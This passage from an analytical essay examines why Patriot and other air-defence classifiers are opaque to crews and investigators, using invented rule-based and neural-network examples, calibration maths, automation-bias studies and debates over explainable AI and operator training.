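Iran Air 655 suggests that showing people the right data is not enough, since the ship had correct altitude data showing the airliner climbing and the crew still reported that it was descending. For PS752, the display was wrong because the unit had set it up incorrectly, and the operator then fired without permission. The Kuwaiti incident offers no evidence either way until someone publishes how the pilot, or whoever fired, identified the targets.

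None of the investigations attributes a shootdown to machine learning. The two Patriot cases show that a crew can be unable to see why a system produced a result even when engineers wrote all its rules.

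## Why is it hard to find out why the system decided as it did?

The difficulty depends on who is asking, because testers may know of faults that operators do not. Before the 2003 war, a series of operational tests showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting weapons to the people who use them, reports that this finding never reached crew training or the units' written procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

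A crew member sees a symbol, some track data and whatever the software returns to a query, and has very little time to use them. The Ministry of Defence says the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Hawley says they had under ten seconds, perhaps because he counts from a later point. A commander is further from the equipment and may not know how a battery is set up, as the tactical director's order before the F/A-18 shootdown showed. Developers can read the code, but they may not know which settings a unit has chosen or how its radar is behaving at the time. Testers can choose the inputs and check the outputs, sometimes without seeing the code. An investigator has months, but only the data that the equipment recorded.

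### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), a study of civilian classifiers such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the workings secret. The person examining them may lack the technical knowledge to understand them. Or the opacity may come from machine learning itself, because the models are very large and need not use any concept that a person would recognise. Disclosure can solve the first problem and training can solve the second, but neither helps much when a model's own developers cannot understand it.

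Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell's work and ask whether anyone could understand the system. A system is opaque in practice if somebody could understand it but the person concerned lacks the skill or time. Even experts can be in this position when a model has more connections than anyone could examine. A system is opaque in principle if nobody can understand it, including its developers. Wood and Rebera give three possible reasons: the mathematics or natural laws behind it may be unknown, its layers may have no meaning that people can identify, or it may rewrite its own program while running.

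They consider virtually every model trained on large data sets opaque in both senses. They exclude systems built from hand-written rules, which they describe as generally transparent. Many people share this view of rule-based systems, and Patriot is a good test of it.

### Four readable rules

In an invented example, a friendly jet with a dead transponder is flying at 250 metres per second, almost straight towards a battery. It was level ten seconds ago and has since been descending at 60 metres per second. The battery's classifier labels a track an anti-radiation missile if it meets all four of these rules.

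| Rule | Value for the jet | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed between 200 and 1,200 m/s | 250 m/s | Yes |
| Descent faster than 50 m/s | 60 m/s | Yes |
| Course within 5° of the battery | 3° | Yes |
| No valid IFF reply | None received | Yes |

The software labels the jet a missile. If the log records the measurements and thresholds the software used, an investigator can see that the jet was descending only 10 metres per second faster than the limit of 50, and that a valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply would have prevented the label. The engineer who chose that limit may still be available to explain it.

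But the software has to calculate the rate of descent by averaging over a period that somebody set. Averaging over the last five seconds gives 60 metres per second. Averaging over the last twenty, which include ten seconds of level flight, gives 30, and the label changes from missile to aircraft. So the label depends on two settings, and someone who read only the four rules would miss one of them. A real system has far more settings, and even twenty that can each be on or off allow 2²⁰ combinations, slightly over a million. The overall behaviour of such a program can be very hard to predict even if every line is readable.

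Hawley's complaint that Patriot's engagement rules were brittle is partly about sharp cut-offs like these. He describes the algorithms as working in black and white, with little capacity for grey. The invented classifier labels the jet an aircraft if it descends at 49 metres per second and a missile if it descends at 51, although the difference is almost no evidence of what the object is.

A brittle rule, which fails in unusual cases, can still be easy to read. Brittleness leads to opacity when the people who rely on the rule cannot tell which cases it will get wrong. Hawley argues that to step in at the right moment, operators need to understand how the control algorithms produce the system's actions. The Army drilled its crews in routines instead, and he thinks this made the crews brittle in the same sense as the software. Both the software and the crew could therefore misjudge a sufficiently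 unusual track.

This lack of knowledge continued after the war. Hawley's 2007 report says that, after a test of upgraded software, the Army's evaluators concluded that operating the system required more than Army training provided. By 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing had said much the same, according to Armed Forces Journal. Hawley writes in the journal that a person needs several years of full-time work to become competent on such a system, and that the Army seldom kept people in one position that long.

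In Wood and Rebera's terms, Patriot's hand-written rules were opaque in practice to its crews but not to its engineers. The Army could have fixed much of this by telling the crews what its testers knew. This fits Wood and Rebera's own view that opacity depends partly on the user, and it means that a system described as "transparent" may still be opaque to the people operating it.

### The same jet and thirteen numbers

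To build a learned classifier, developers supply many tracks with the correct labels. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Nicholas Carroll writes in *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2026), an essay on the Australian defence website The Forge, that the result has no line of code of the form "if X then do Y".

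A very small example network has four inputs, two intermediate units and one output. Its inputs are the jet's speed (s = 0.25), rate of descent (d = 0.6), alignment with the battery (a = 0.9) and missing IFF reply (i = 1), each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights are invented, but a trained network would do the same kind of arithmetic.

u₁ = max(0, 1.2s + 2.0d − 0.5a + 0.8i − 0.6) = 1.25

u₂ = max(0, −0.8s + 1.0d + 1.5a − 0.4i − 0.3) = 1.05

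z = 1.6u₁ + 1.2u₂ − 0.9 = 2.36

A last step, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), turns z into a score between 0 and 1. For the jet the score is 0.91, and the screen shows "missile, 91 per cent".

The log can store all these numbers, and anyone can repeat the calculation, but none of the numbers stands for "descends like a missile". The missing IFF reply raises the score through u₁ and lowers it through u₂, and you have to do the arithmetic to find out which effect is larger.

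If the jet's transponder had been working, i would have been 0 and the score would still have been 83 per cent, so the network would have labelled a friendly aircraft a missile even though it had answered correctly. Anyone who read the fourth rule of the rule-based classifier would know that it could not make this mistake, but to find out whether the network would, someone has to think of the question and run the model again.

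| Question | Log of the rules | Log of the network |
|---|---|---|
| What did the classifier receive? | Four values | Four values |
| Which condition produced the label? | All four, with the margin on each | No single one; 13 numbers combined |
| Would an IFF reply have changed the label? | Yes, from reading rule four | No, from running the model again |
| Was the jet really descending at 60 m/s? | The log cannot show this | The log cannot show this |

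A patient engineer could find the IFF flaw with pencil and paper because there are only thirteen numbers to check. Wood and Rebera accept that small learned models may be transparent for this reason. An image-recognition network can have millions of weights, and its inputs are pixels. Unlike a rate of descent, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so the engineer has much less to start from.

Suppose the jet was flying level and radar interference produced the figure of 60 in the last row of the table. Given the true value, both classifiers would have called it an aircraft, because the second rule would not have been met and the network's score would have dropped to 43 per cent. But both logs show a descent of 60 metres per second followed by correct processing. An investigator would need the raw radar echoes, data from a second sensor or the aircraft's own recorder to discover the error.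 Clearer rules would not have exposed the false track before the F/A-18 shootdown, which was a fault of this type according to Hawley.

### What 91 per cent means

The arithmetic does not guarantee that the network's score is a probability, although it looks like one. Doubling the three numbers in the line for z would raise z from 2.36 to 4.72 and the score from 91 to 99 per cent. Every track would keep its label, because doubling z cannot change whether it is above or below zero. The classifier would therefore be wrong just as often, even though its scores would indicate much more confidence.

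A score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. Of all the tracks that score 0.9, 90 per cent should turn out to be missiles. To check this, testers sort tracks into groups by score and count the missiles in each. If 200 tracks score about 0.9 and only 120 of them are missiles, the classifier is overconfident by 30 percentage points in that group. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps:

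ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |m − c|

where n is the number of tracks in a group, N the total number of tracks, m the share of the group that are missiles and c the group's average score.

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that modern neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, and tended to be overconfident. They could correct much of the error by dividing a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. But developers have to choose that number using test data, and it may be wrong when conditions in the air differ from those in the data.

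Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if the mix of objects in the sky differs from the mix used in testing. Suppose testers use equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them. Missiles then score 95 per cent 19 times as often as friendly aircraft do (95 ÷ 5). The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in Iraq in 2003 at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, the odds that a track scoring 95 per cent is a missile are 19 to 4,000, a probability of about half of one per cent.

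The figure is rough, and during a salvo there might be more missiles than aircraft in view, but the screen would show 95 per cent either way. Someone who knew the current ratio of missiles to aircraft could easily correct the score, but in a war nobody knows what that ratio will be over the next ten minutes.

Carroll imagines a soldier whose targeting system marks a building, with high confidence, as holding enemy fighters but gives no reason. A reason would help the soldier, and it might help as much to know how often the system had been right at that level of confidence in similar places.

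### Evidence from other equipment

Armed forces combine sensors because each has weaknesses. If two radars measure the height of one aircraft, the software can average the readings and give more weight to the more precise radar:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the errors the designers expect from each radar. Suppose the designers expect the radars to be equally precise, but one is badly aligned. The good radar reports 6,000 metres, the bad one reports 3,000, and the screen shows 4,500, a height neither radar measured.

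When the software combines two different radar readings into a single figure of 4,500 metres, the screen looks the same as it would if both radars had reported 4,500 metres. Once the software has discarded the separate readings, nobody can tell which sensor was wrong or even that the two disagreed. Designers can keep the readings and add a warning for large differences, though that gives a busy crew one more thing to watch.

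Before it can average anything, the software has to decide whether two reports are about the same object, a step called track correlation. A mistake can make one aircraft appear as two tracks, or two aircraft appear as one. The Defense Science Board judged that the forces were "a long way" from routinely sharing and matching tracks between Patriot, Aegis and AWACS radar aircraft, although it found that people tended to assume this already happened. Hawley reports that dropped tracks, wrongly correlated tracks and lost network connections were still far too frequent in the later test of upgraded software.

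A network can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose the odds that an object is hostile start at 1 to 10, and a battery's radar data make "hostile" four times as likely, which raises the odds to 4 to 10, a probability of 29 per cent. The battery passes its assessment to a neighbour, whose software sends it back as its own report. If the first battery's software treats this report as independent evidence and multiplies by four again, the odds become 16 to 10, or 62 per cent, without any new radar data. The first battery's log contains two reports that agree, and an investigator would also need the neighbour's log to find out that both came from the same radar.

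Patriot had the opposite problem in 2003. The Defense Science Board described a battery as "very much alone" on the battlefield and welcomed plans for a successor system with many more connections to other air defences. Those connections would give crews the wider view that the battery lacked in the Tornado case, but crews would also act more often on data from equipment they cannot inspect.

Some of that equipment will use machine learning even where the final step is a written rule. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, an intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir. It collects data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media, and learned models pick out objects such as vehicles. According to Palantir, users can then write rules that trigger an alert. A rule such as "alert if a hostile vehicle comes within five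 kilometres" is easy to read, but it doesn't make the whole system transparent, because a learned model may have determined what counts as a vehicle.

### The right version, and permission to see it

An investigator also needs the version of the software that was running on the day. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain and replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. Investigations of shootdowns are slow. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, announced the findings on the Tornado almost 14 months after it was shot down. A model retrained every month would have gone through about a dozen versions by then.

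Rule-based software also changes, but engineers can compare two versions of a program and list the lines that differ. Retraining can change every weight a little, and engineers can learn almost nothing from a list of those changes about which tracks will get a new label. They can repeat a decision exactly only if someone has kept the old weights, the settings and the inputs.

Even close allies may find it hard to get the information they need from each other. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee gives two reasons for the delay in the Tornado inquiry, which examined the deaths of two British airmen. The investigators were waiting for a study of the aircraft's IFF by QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, and they had difficulty getting technical data from the United States in a format that British systems could use. The second reason sounds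 more like incompatible files than a refusal to share data.

Much of the secrecy has a sound military purpose. If an enemy learned that the hypothetical classifier ignores anything descending at less than 50 metres per second, it could build a missile that descends at 45. But secrecy also hinders outside researchers, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that some of their account rests on "educated guesswork". It harms crews too if officials restrict the list of known faults as tightly as the classification rules.

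Firms able to build advanced systems either do not make them explainable or keep their methods proprietary for fear of losing a competitive advantage, according to Lindelauf and Meerveld's *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025). They also see a gap between how the defence industry portrays its products and what those products can do in complex operations. One of their examples is Avalor's Nexus, apparently the same software that Intelic tested in the Netherlands in 2026.

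Outsiders struggle to tell whether a claim of secrecy is justified. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that decision-makers who cite trade secrets, or the danger that people will game the system, may be covering for self-serving behaviour. They are writing about algorithms in general, but armies have the same incentives. Hawley writes that when the Army's developers asked for approval to release the upgraded Patriot software, they gave the usual assurances and mostly ignored the human-performance problems that the test had shown. No trade secret was involved, but anyone who saw only the request would have had little reason to ask for the test results.

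Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest that makers keep their systems closed to the market but let trusted government partners audit them under strict contracts. This would be a clear improvement for a rule-based system, where an auditor's main obstacle is lack of access to the code. They add that modern AI systems are becoming harder to understand and verify, which access alone does not solve.

### What learning adds

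Even an investigator with the weights, the training data, the log and plenty of time could still struggle to explain the system's decision. Researchers have made some progress in understanding large networks. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, in which its researchers followed some of the internal steps behind particular answers. Even with short, simple prompts, their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

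Language models are far larger than a network that recognises drones would need to be, so these figures do not carry over directly. They do suggest that "opaque in principle" is too strong if it means that nobody will ever understand such a model. Wood and Rebera's definition includes things that are merely not yet known. The difference between "not yet known" and "unknowable" hardly matters to a crew with 47 seconds, but an investigator may find a method that takes hours acceptable.

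Smaller networks are not necessarily easy to explain either. Lindelauf and Meerveld write that even in object detection, a fairly narrow task, how well anyone can explain a model depends heavily on its design, its training data and where it is used, and that explanations often get worse when the data change. Their article is an argument and reports no experiments or measurements, and both men help run a Dutch defence data-science centre of the kind they want governments to fund. But they work on these models for a military, and their view of the technology is less favourable than one might expect from people in that position.

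Machine learning also makes it harder to trace a fault to a human choice. The RAF board could trace Patriot's broad missile criteria to a choice engineers had made. With a learned model, Wood and Rebera note, people may not know which parts of the program come from human instructions and which from statistical patterns in the training data. An investigator might have to work out which of many thousands of examples led the model to treat a descending jet as a missile, and there may be no small group responsible.

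Repairs to the network are less predictable for the same reason. An engineer can raise the descent threshold in the invented rules from 50 to 70 metres per second and know that only tracks descending at between 50 and 70 will be affected. Those tracks will no longer count as missiles, even if some of them are. To correct the network, developers would probably add more descending jets to the training data and train it again. Retraining could change all thirteen numbers, as well as the labels of tracks unrelated to descending jets, so the developers would have to test the whole model again.

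A learned system does not always leave a crew worse off. Wood and Rebera give the example of a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing, without knowing how the model works. A crew could check the output of an image-recognition network that looks for enemy drones in the same way, if the picture reaches them in time and is clear enough to judge.

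## Can a supervising crew catch the errors, and do explanations help?

In automatic mode, a crew has to notice a wrong classification and stop the launch, usually after hours without needing to intervene. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the U.S. Army's air-defence artillery, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question reached Hawley, who thinks people are very poor at this work and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

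### Watching and taking over

Attention to a quiet display fades quickly. During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts. He had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report occasional double steps. After about half an hour they missed noticeably more of them.

According to Hawley, automation makes this worse in two ways. Operators have less to do from moment to moment but more status indicators to watch, because the system has more components. And the longer the system runs without a failure, the more they trust it and the less often they check it.

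An operator who handles every step of an engagement knows the recent history of each track. When something goes wrong, an operator who has only been watching must first find out which tracks matter, which sensors are working and what the system is about to do. Hawley cites considerable evidence that such operators notice abnormal events later and take longer to resume control. Vane's "minute of panic" was the Patriot crews' scramble to catch up.

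Skills also decay without practice, as airlines have found with pilots who rely heavily on the autopilot. Simulators help, but it is difficult to train people for extreme situations, which are the ones where a skilled person needs to step in. Hawley therefore rejects the common belief that a more automated system needs operators with less expertise. Contrary to his advice, the Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War.

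### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley takes the phrase "dangerous middle ground" from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. It describes a system that needs human help too often to run alone, but too rarely for the humans to stay ready to help.

A little arithmetic shows why the middle ground is hard to leave. Suppose the software mislabels a share e of all tracks. The crew catches a share h of those errors, but it also overrides a share f of the correct labels. The crew reduces the total number of errors only if

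e × h > (1 − e) × f

If the software mislabels one track in ten and the crew catches half of those errors, the crew reduces the total number of errors as long as it wrongly overrides fewer than about one in 18 correct labels. If the software mislabels one track in 1,000, the same crew must wrongly override fewer than about one in 2,000. As the software improves, the crew therefore has to make fewer wrong overrides to be useful, but it also gets less practice at disagreeing with the software.

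The inequality wrongly treats all errors as equally bad. When few missiles are coming, a commander may accept many needless delays to save one friendly aircraft, but in a heavy attack each wrong override could let a missile through.

Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. In the terms above, h is close to zero, meaning the crew can stop a launch but almost never does so when it should. American policy has long required "positive human control" over such systems. Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined this requirement, and that in practice officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting it.

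Hawley spent years telling the Army this, so he is not a neutral witness. But he made the argument beforehand, in a 1992 working paper that applied research on automation to air defence. He recalls a senior member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. He himself claims only that specialists in his field can predict well what kinds of errors people will make, but very poorly when and how often they will make them.

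### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air-defence systems has in some situations become "meaningless" in two senses. Control has little significance when the system works too fast, and the task is too complex, for a person to deliberate. It has also lost meaning over the years as each upgrade has handed more of the work to machines. They add that militaries have come to accept this smaller human role as normal without openly debating it.

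They propose three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it.

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 probably met none of these. But before the war the Army could have warned them about the software's known misclassifications, given them working communications and trained them to question the system. This suggests that good training, staffing and command practice could restore much of the control that crews have lost, a less pessimistic conclusion than Bode and Watts draw.

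Hawley is the best source for this reply, although he is not optimistic. He recommends that crews treat the system as fallible, learn from experience when to trust it, and become experts by practising on difficult cases. He also wants developers to test prototypes with skilled operators early enough to change the design, because the Army's formal tests usually come too late for that. He cites aircraft-carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control as organisations that stay reliable in dangerous work through constant wariness, but in his view Patriot units had not reached that standard by 2017.

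The U.S. Navy's use of Aegis is the usual example of better practice. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, compared Aegis with Patriot in his book *Army of None* (2018). He described Aegis crews who prepare engagement settings for the threats they expect in a particular area, test those settings in advance and use a switch that blocks firing until someone deliberately turns it. Patriot crews had instead learned to trust the settings they were given.

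Scharre's comparison is persuasive about culture, but it rests largely on interviews and a visit to a training centre, and he had no error rates for the two services. The Navy's approach does not remove the problem, since Aegis ships also fired on Iran Air 655 and on the F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The crew of the Gettysburg, which fired on the F/A-18, had spent little time working with its strike group, so that case may show how quickly good practice lapses.

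The Army has tried only part of the remedy. After 2003 it accepted that Patriot is not always right, added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like the shootdowns into its training. Hawley reports that the training did not become much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Bode and Watts call stringent training necessary but "not a panacea".

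Differences in available time explain much of this disagreement. With 47 seconds and one track, a well-trained crew with a working radio can do something useful. When a close-in weapon responds in six seconds, even a well-trained person can't scrutinise the decision, and Bode and Watts are right about the operator at the console. Any real human judgement then has to come earlier, when someone decides to switch the system on.

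### What experiments show about automation bias

Armed Forces Journal reports that Hawley's team found automation bias among the Patriot crews, meaning the crews relied on the system without the checking it called for. The team made this diagnosis after the event, so it could not compare people who had a machine's advice with people who didn't, as an experiment can.

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but failed to flag a few events. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of those events, while students without it responded to 97 per cent. Those with the aid also often followed a wrong recommendation when accurate gauges contradicted it. A professional crew might do better than students in a laboratory.

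In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI tended to over-trust it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make a crew more credulous. However, the result is a correlation in a survey of the public, so it does not show that teaching people about AI changes how they use it.

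*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares respondents at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Each person classified aircraft in ten scenarios as belonging to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They gave a first answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether it came with high or low confidence. A control group received no advice.

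This design can separate trusting too much, where someone drops a right answer because of bad advice, from trusting too little, where someone keeps a wrong answer despite good advice. Other studies mix these mistakes together. Comparing responses to the machine with responses to the human analyst shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general.

But the experiment's respondents commit to an answer before they see any advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the software's label from the start and may never form an independent opinion. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much a crew would defer to the software. Respondents can also see the aircraft's wings and tails, which a radar track does not show.

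In 2024, the Australian team of Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran experiments in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Some participants saw the scenes with labels from Athena AI, a commercial product that marks objects such as people and vehicles, and others saw them without. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes, where participants felt confident in what they could see.

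The team concludes that some of the worry and some of the optimism about such tools are premature. That is fair for the scenes they used. But "no significant difference" can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect a modest one, and simple scenes leave little for advice to change. A crew cannot check radar symbols by eye. People probably rely most on a machine when they have little evidence of their own. That would only partly reconcile this result with Skitka's, because her students had accurate gauges in front of them and still missed events.

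None of these experiments tested trained air-defence crews at a radar display, with seconds to decide and only one error in a thousand tracks. Such a study would be slow and expensive because each participant would have to see many correct classifications before a wrong one. For now, the evidence that crews over-trust these systems comes from civilian experiments and Patriot's record, which agree.

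### One label, three explanations

Explainable AI is supposed to help by giving the crew a reason along with the label. The invented thirteen-number network, which scored the descending jet at 91 per cent "missile", shows what such a reason might look like.

A feature list ranks the inputs by how much they affected the network's output. One simple way to make it is to change each input in turn and run the network again.

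| Change to the jet's data | Score for "missile" |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Descent set to zero | 43% |
| IFF reply received | 83% |
| Course well away from the battery | 86% |
| Speed set to zero | 89% |

The list correctly puts the descent first. But the last row describes a jet motionless in the air, which is impossible, so the network's answer is of little use. The list also leaves out the effect of changing inputs together. Changing the IFF reply and the course one at a time lowers the score by less than 15 points in total, while changing both together lowers it by 25. A widely used method called SHAP accounts for this by averaging each input's effect over many combinations. But it still compares the jet with a reference case, and a different reference can produce a different ranking.

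A counterfactual gives a change that would have reversed the label. For this jet, the screen could read "Aircraft, if descending at less than about 6 metres per second." This is short, and the crew can check the descent rate against another radar. But it holds only if everything else stays the same. If a jet flying level also answers the IFF query, the network's score rises from 43 to 53 per cent, and the network labels the jet a missile.

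A correct IFF reply lowers the score of a descending jet but raises the score of a jet in level flight. An operator who learned from the first explanation that a missing reply counts against an aircraft would be wrong about the next one, because each explanation was accurate only for its own track and not as a general rule.

A heatmap colours the parts of the input that most affected the score. It usually covers an image, but it could also colour the jet's path over the last twenty seconds, and the ten seconds of descent would probably be brightest. The crew would see which part of the path affected the score most, but not whether the system was responding to a dive, a turn or a burst of interference.

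Heatmaps can also look convincing when the label is absurd. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other that it was a transverse flute, and they were very similar. Anyone who saw only the first would have thought that the model was sensibly basing its answer on the dog's face.

None of the three methods would expose a descent that interference had created, because they all start from the data the network received.

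### The harpoon

The most detailed published example of such a display is in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. In its hypothetical scenario, a submarine scans the surface through a camera mast. The software finds three vessels and labels two civilian. It cannot classify the third, so it draws a red box around that vessel, shows the officer its confidence in each label and warns that a wrong choice could endanger either the submarine or civilians.

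The officer clicks to acknowledge the warning, and the software logs the click. Two heatmaps then appear, one for each label. The "military" heatmap is brightest at the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon for hunting whales and concludes that this is a fishing boat. It is still heading towards the submarine, so the officer orders a dive to avoid a collision.

To show that the idea is feasible, the white paper's engineers ran a real classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. It gave 28 per cent to "training ship", which they count as a rather civilian class, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat". They made the heatmaps with RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the picture and records how the score changes. Areas appear bright if the score tends to be high when they are visible. The heatmaps showed that the harpoon had raised the score for "patrol boat" and the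 rigging had raised the score for "training ship".

This example shows well that a heatmap can locate a model's mistake. It does not show that officers make better decisions with one, because the white paper describes a design and tests no users. Its screens are schematic, its only photograph was hand-picked, and nobody measured whether the system shortens the officer's reaction time, as the paper claims.

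The example also doesn't show how much the heatmap helped. The officer identified the boat by zooming in and knowing what a whaling harpoon looks like. An officer with a zoom button and a warning that the software was unsure might have done just as well. A user test could measure the heatmap's contribution by giving some officers the heatmap and others only the zoom.

The warning appeared because the two scores were low and close together. A wrong answer with 91 per cent confidence would not trigger it, and the officer would have no particular reason to open the heatmaps. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB rightly say that a system must be able to report its uncertainty, but neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

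In a second scenario from the white paper, software monitoring a military camp from the air detects a group of people, and a bar chart shows which features contributed most to its assessment. The software cannot distinguish whether the people are playing or running. The officer turns a camera on them and sees children at play. In both scenarios a closer look resolved the uncertainty, and the explanation at most showed the officer where to look, but a Patriot crew usually has no camera for such a check.

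### Whom the explanation is for

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks militaries expect too much from explanations. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that explanations are valuable mainly to the people who design and repair a system, and much less to those who use it in combat.

Wood observes that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Explainable AI does not apply to a close-in gun that selects its targets mainly by speed and heading, and the gun's users need only to predict when it will work. If a weapon operates with no human watching, no one would read an explanation during the mission. For systems with a supervisor, Wood sees a dilemma, because a short explanation may omit the factor that matters and a full one takes longer to read than the fight allows.

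He also worries that if a system comes with explanations, commanders may assume that anyone with general training can operate it, or officials may treat explainability as a "check box" and approve a system that nobody knows well. He cites Iran Air 655 as a case where explanations would not have helped. The Vincennes had no learned system to explain, and he attributes the disaster to poor cooperation between the crew, the machine and other units.

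Time pressure supports his view. If an operator needs 15 seconds to open a heatmap, study it and zoom in, that uses about a third of the 47 seconds available for one slow missile. With twelve missiles in the air, the crew has under four seconds for each, too little to use the heatmaps at all. The submarine officer was under less pressure, with an unlikely threat and a slow boat.

But Wood dismisses the simpler systems too quickly. Patriot's hand-written rules were also opaque to its crews. An explanation such as "matches a general missile profile; no IFF reply" might have saved the Tornado, and it takes about two seconds to read. Some useful explanations are short, whether or not the system uses machine learning.

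Wood and Hawley also disagree about what an operator must know. Wood thinks it is enough to know when the system works and when it fails, while Hawley wants operators to understand its algorithms. Wood's standard is sufficient for known faults, since a training manual can list them. But a crew has little chance of suspecting a fault that nobody has seen before unless it has the understanding Hawley wants, which few crews will have the time to acquire.

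Wood's argument is stronger for testers and designers, who can use explanations that would be useless in combat. They can make heatmaps for thousands of images and look for patterns. If harpoons often push the score towards "military", they can collect more pictures of whaling ships, retrain the model and check whether the problem has gone. A single heatmap may mislead them, but they can test what it suggests by painting out the harpoon and running the model again.

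Investigators have time too, but they have to explain one particular decision. They need the stored inputs, the right software version and a record of what the crew saw. The submarine design would help by logging every warning and click, but a click would not show whether the officer understood the heatmap. A board inclined to hindsight could still treat the log as proof that the crew had been properly warned.

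### Learning the system's habits

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes familiarity as an alternative to explanations. Militaries would treat the operator of an opaque system as its handler, like a soldier who works with a combat dog. A dog's mind is opaque, and the dog sometimes misbehaves, but a good handler can tell when that is likely. Wood uses his own Labrador as an example. In his 2024 article, he lists six kinds of sniffing that he can tell apart, and doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger much.

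The proposal would involve handlers throughout the system's life. They would be present while engineers train the model, so that they learn what data it is trained on and see the mistakes it makes. They would also try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and they would be accountable for the result. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and would have a say in retraining.

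Wood expects this to give handlers more reliable "gut feelings", which work faster than reading an explanation. That speed is the proposal's main attraction for air defence. An operator who has seen a network confuse descending jets with missiles a hundred times might hesitate at the next one within a second or two. But a six-second engagement would leave barely enough time to act on the feeling, and a salvo would leave no time for most tracks.

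A quick intuition is useful only if it is right. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only when situations contain regular cues and they get plenty of practice with prompt feedback. A dog handler has both every day, but a Patriot crew may serve for years without firing, and it sees the system's behaviour only as a symbol and some numbers. Simulators could supply the practice if they reproduced the errors the system makes in war, including those nobody has discovered yet.

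Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and machines. One faulty AI system can spread its mistake across many networked weapons, and an enemy can corrupt its data. Soldiers may also become too attached to equipment that commanders want to be expendable. He mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

Two further differences matter more for air defence. A dog has one or a few handlers, while hundreds of crews might use copies of the same model, and most of them could not have been present when engineers trained it. And a dog remains the same animal, but if developers replace the model every month, some of what its operators have learned becomes wrong each time, and they may not know which part. The Army's practice of moving Patriot operators on early would also leave them little time to develop an instinct for how the system behaves.

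Familiarity can also lead to the complacency that Hawley describes, since a handler who has seen a system succeed for months has good reason to trust it. The best safeguard Wood offers is to have handlers try to make the system fail. This closely resembles Hawley's advice to train crews on hard cases, although Wood reasons from the example of dogs and Hawley from decades of experience with Patriot.

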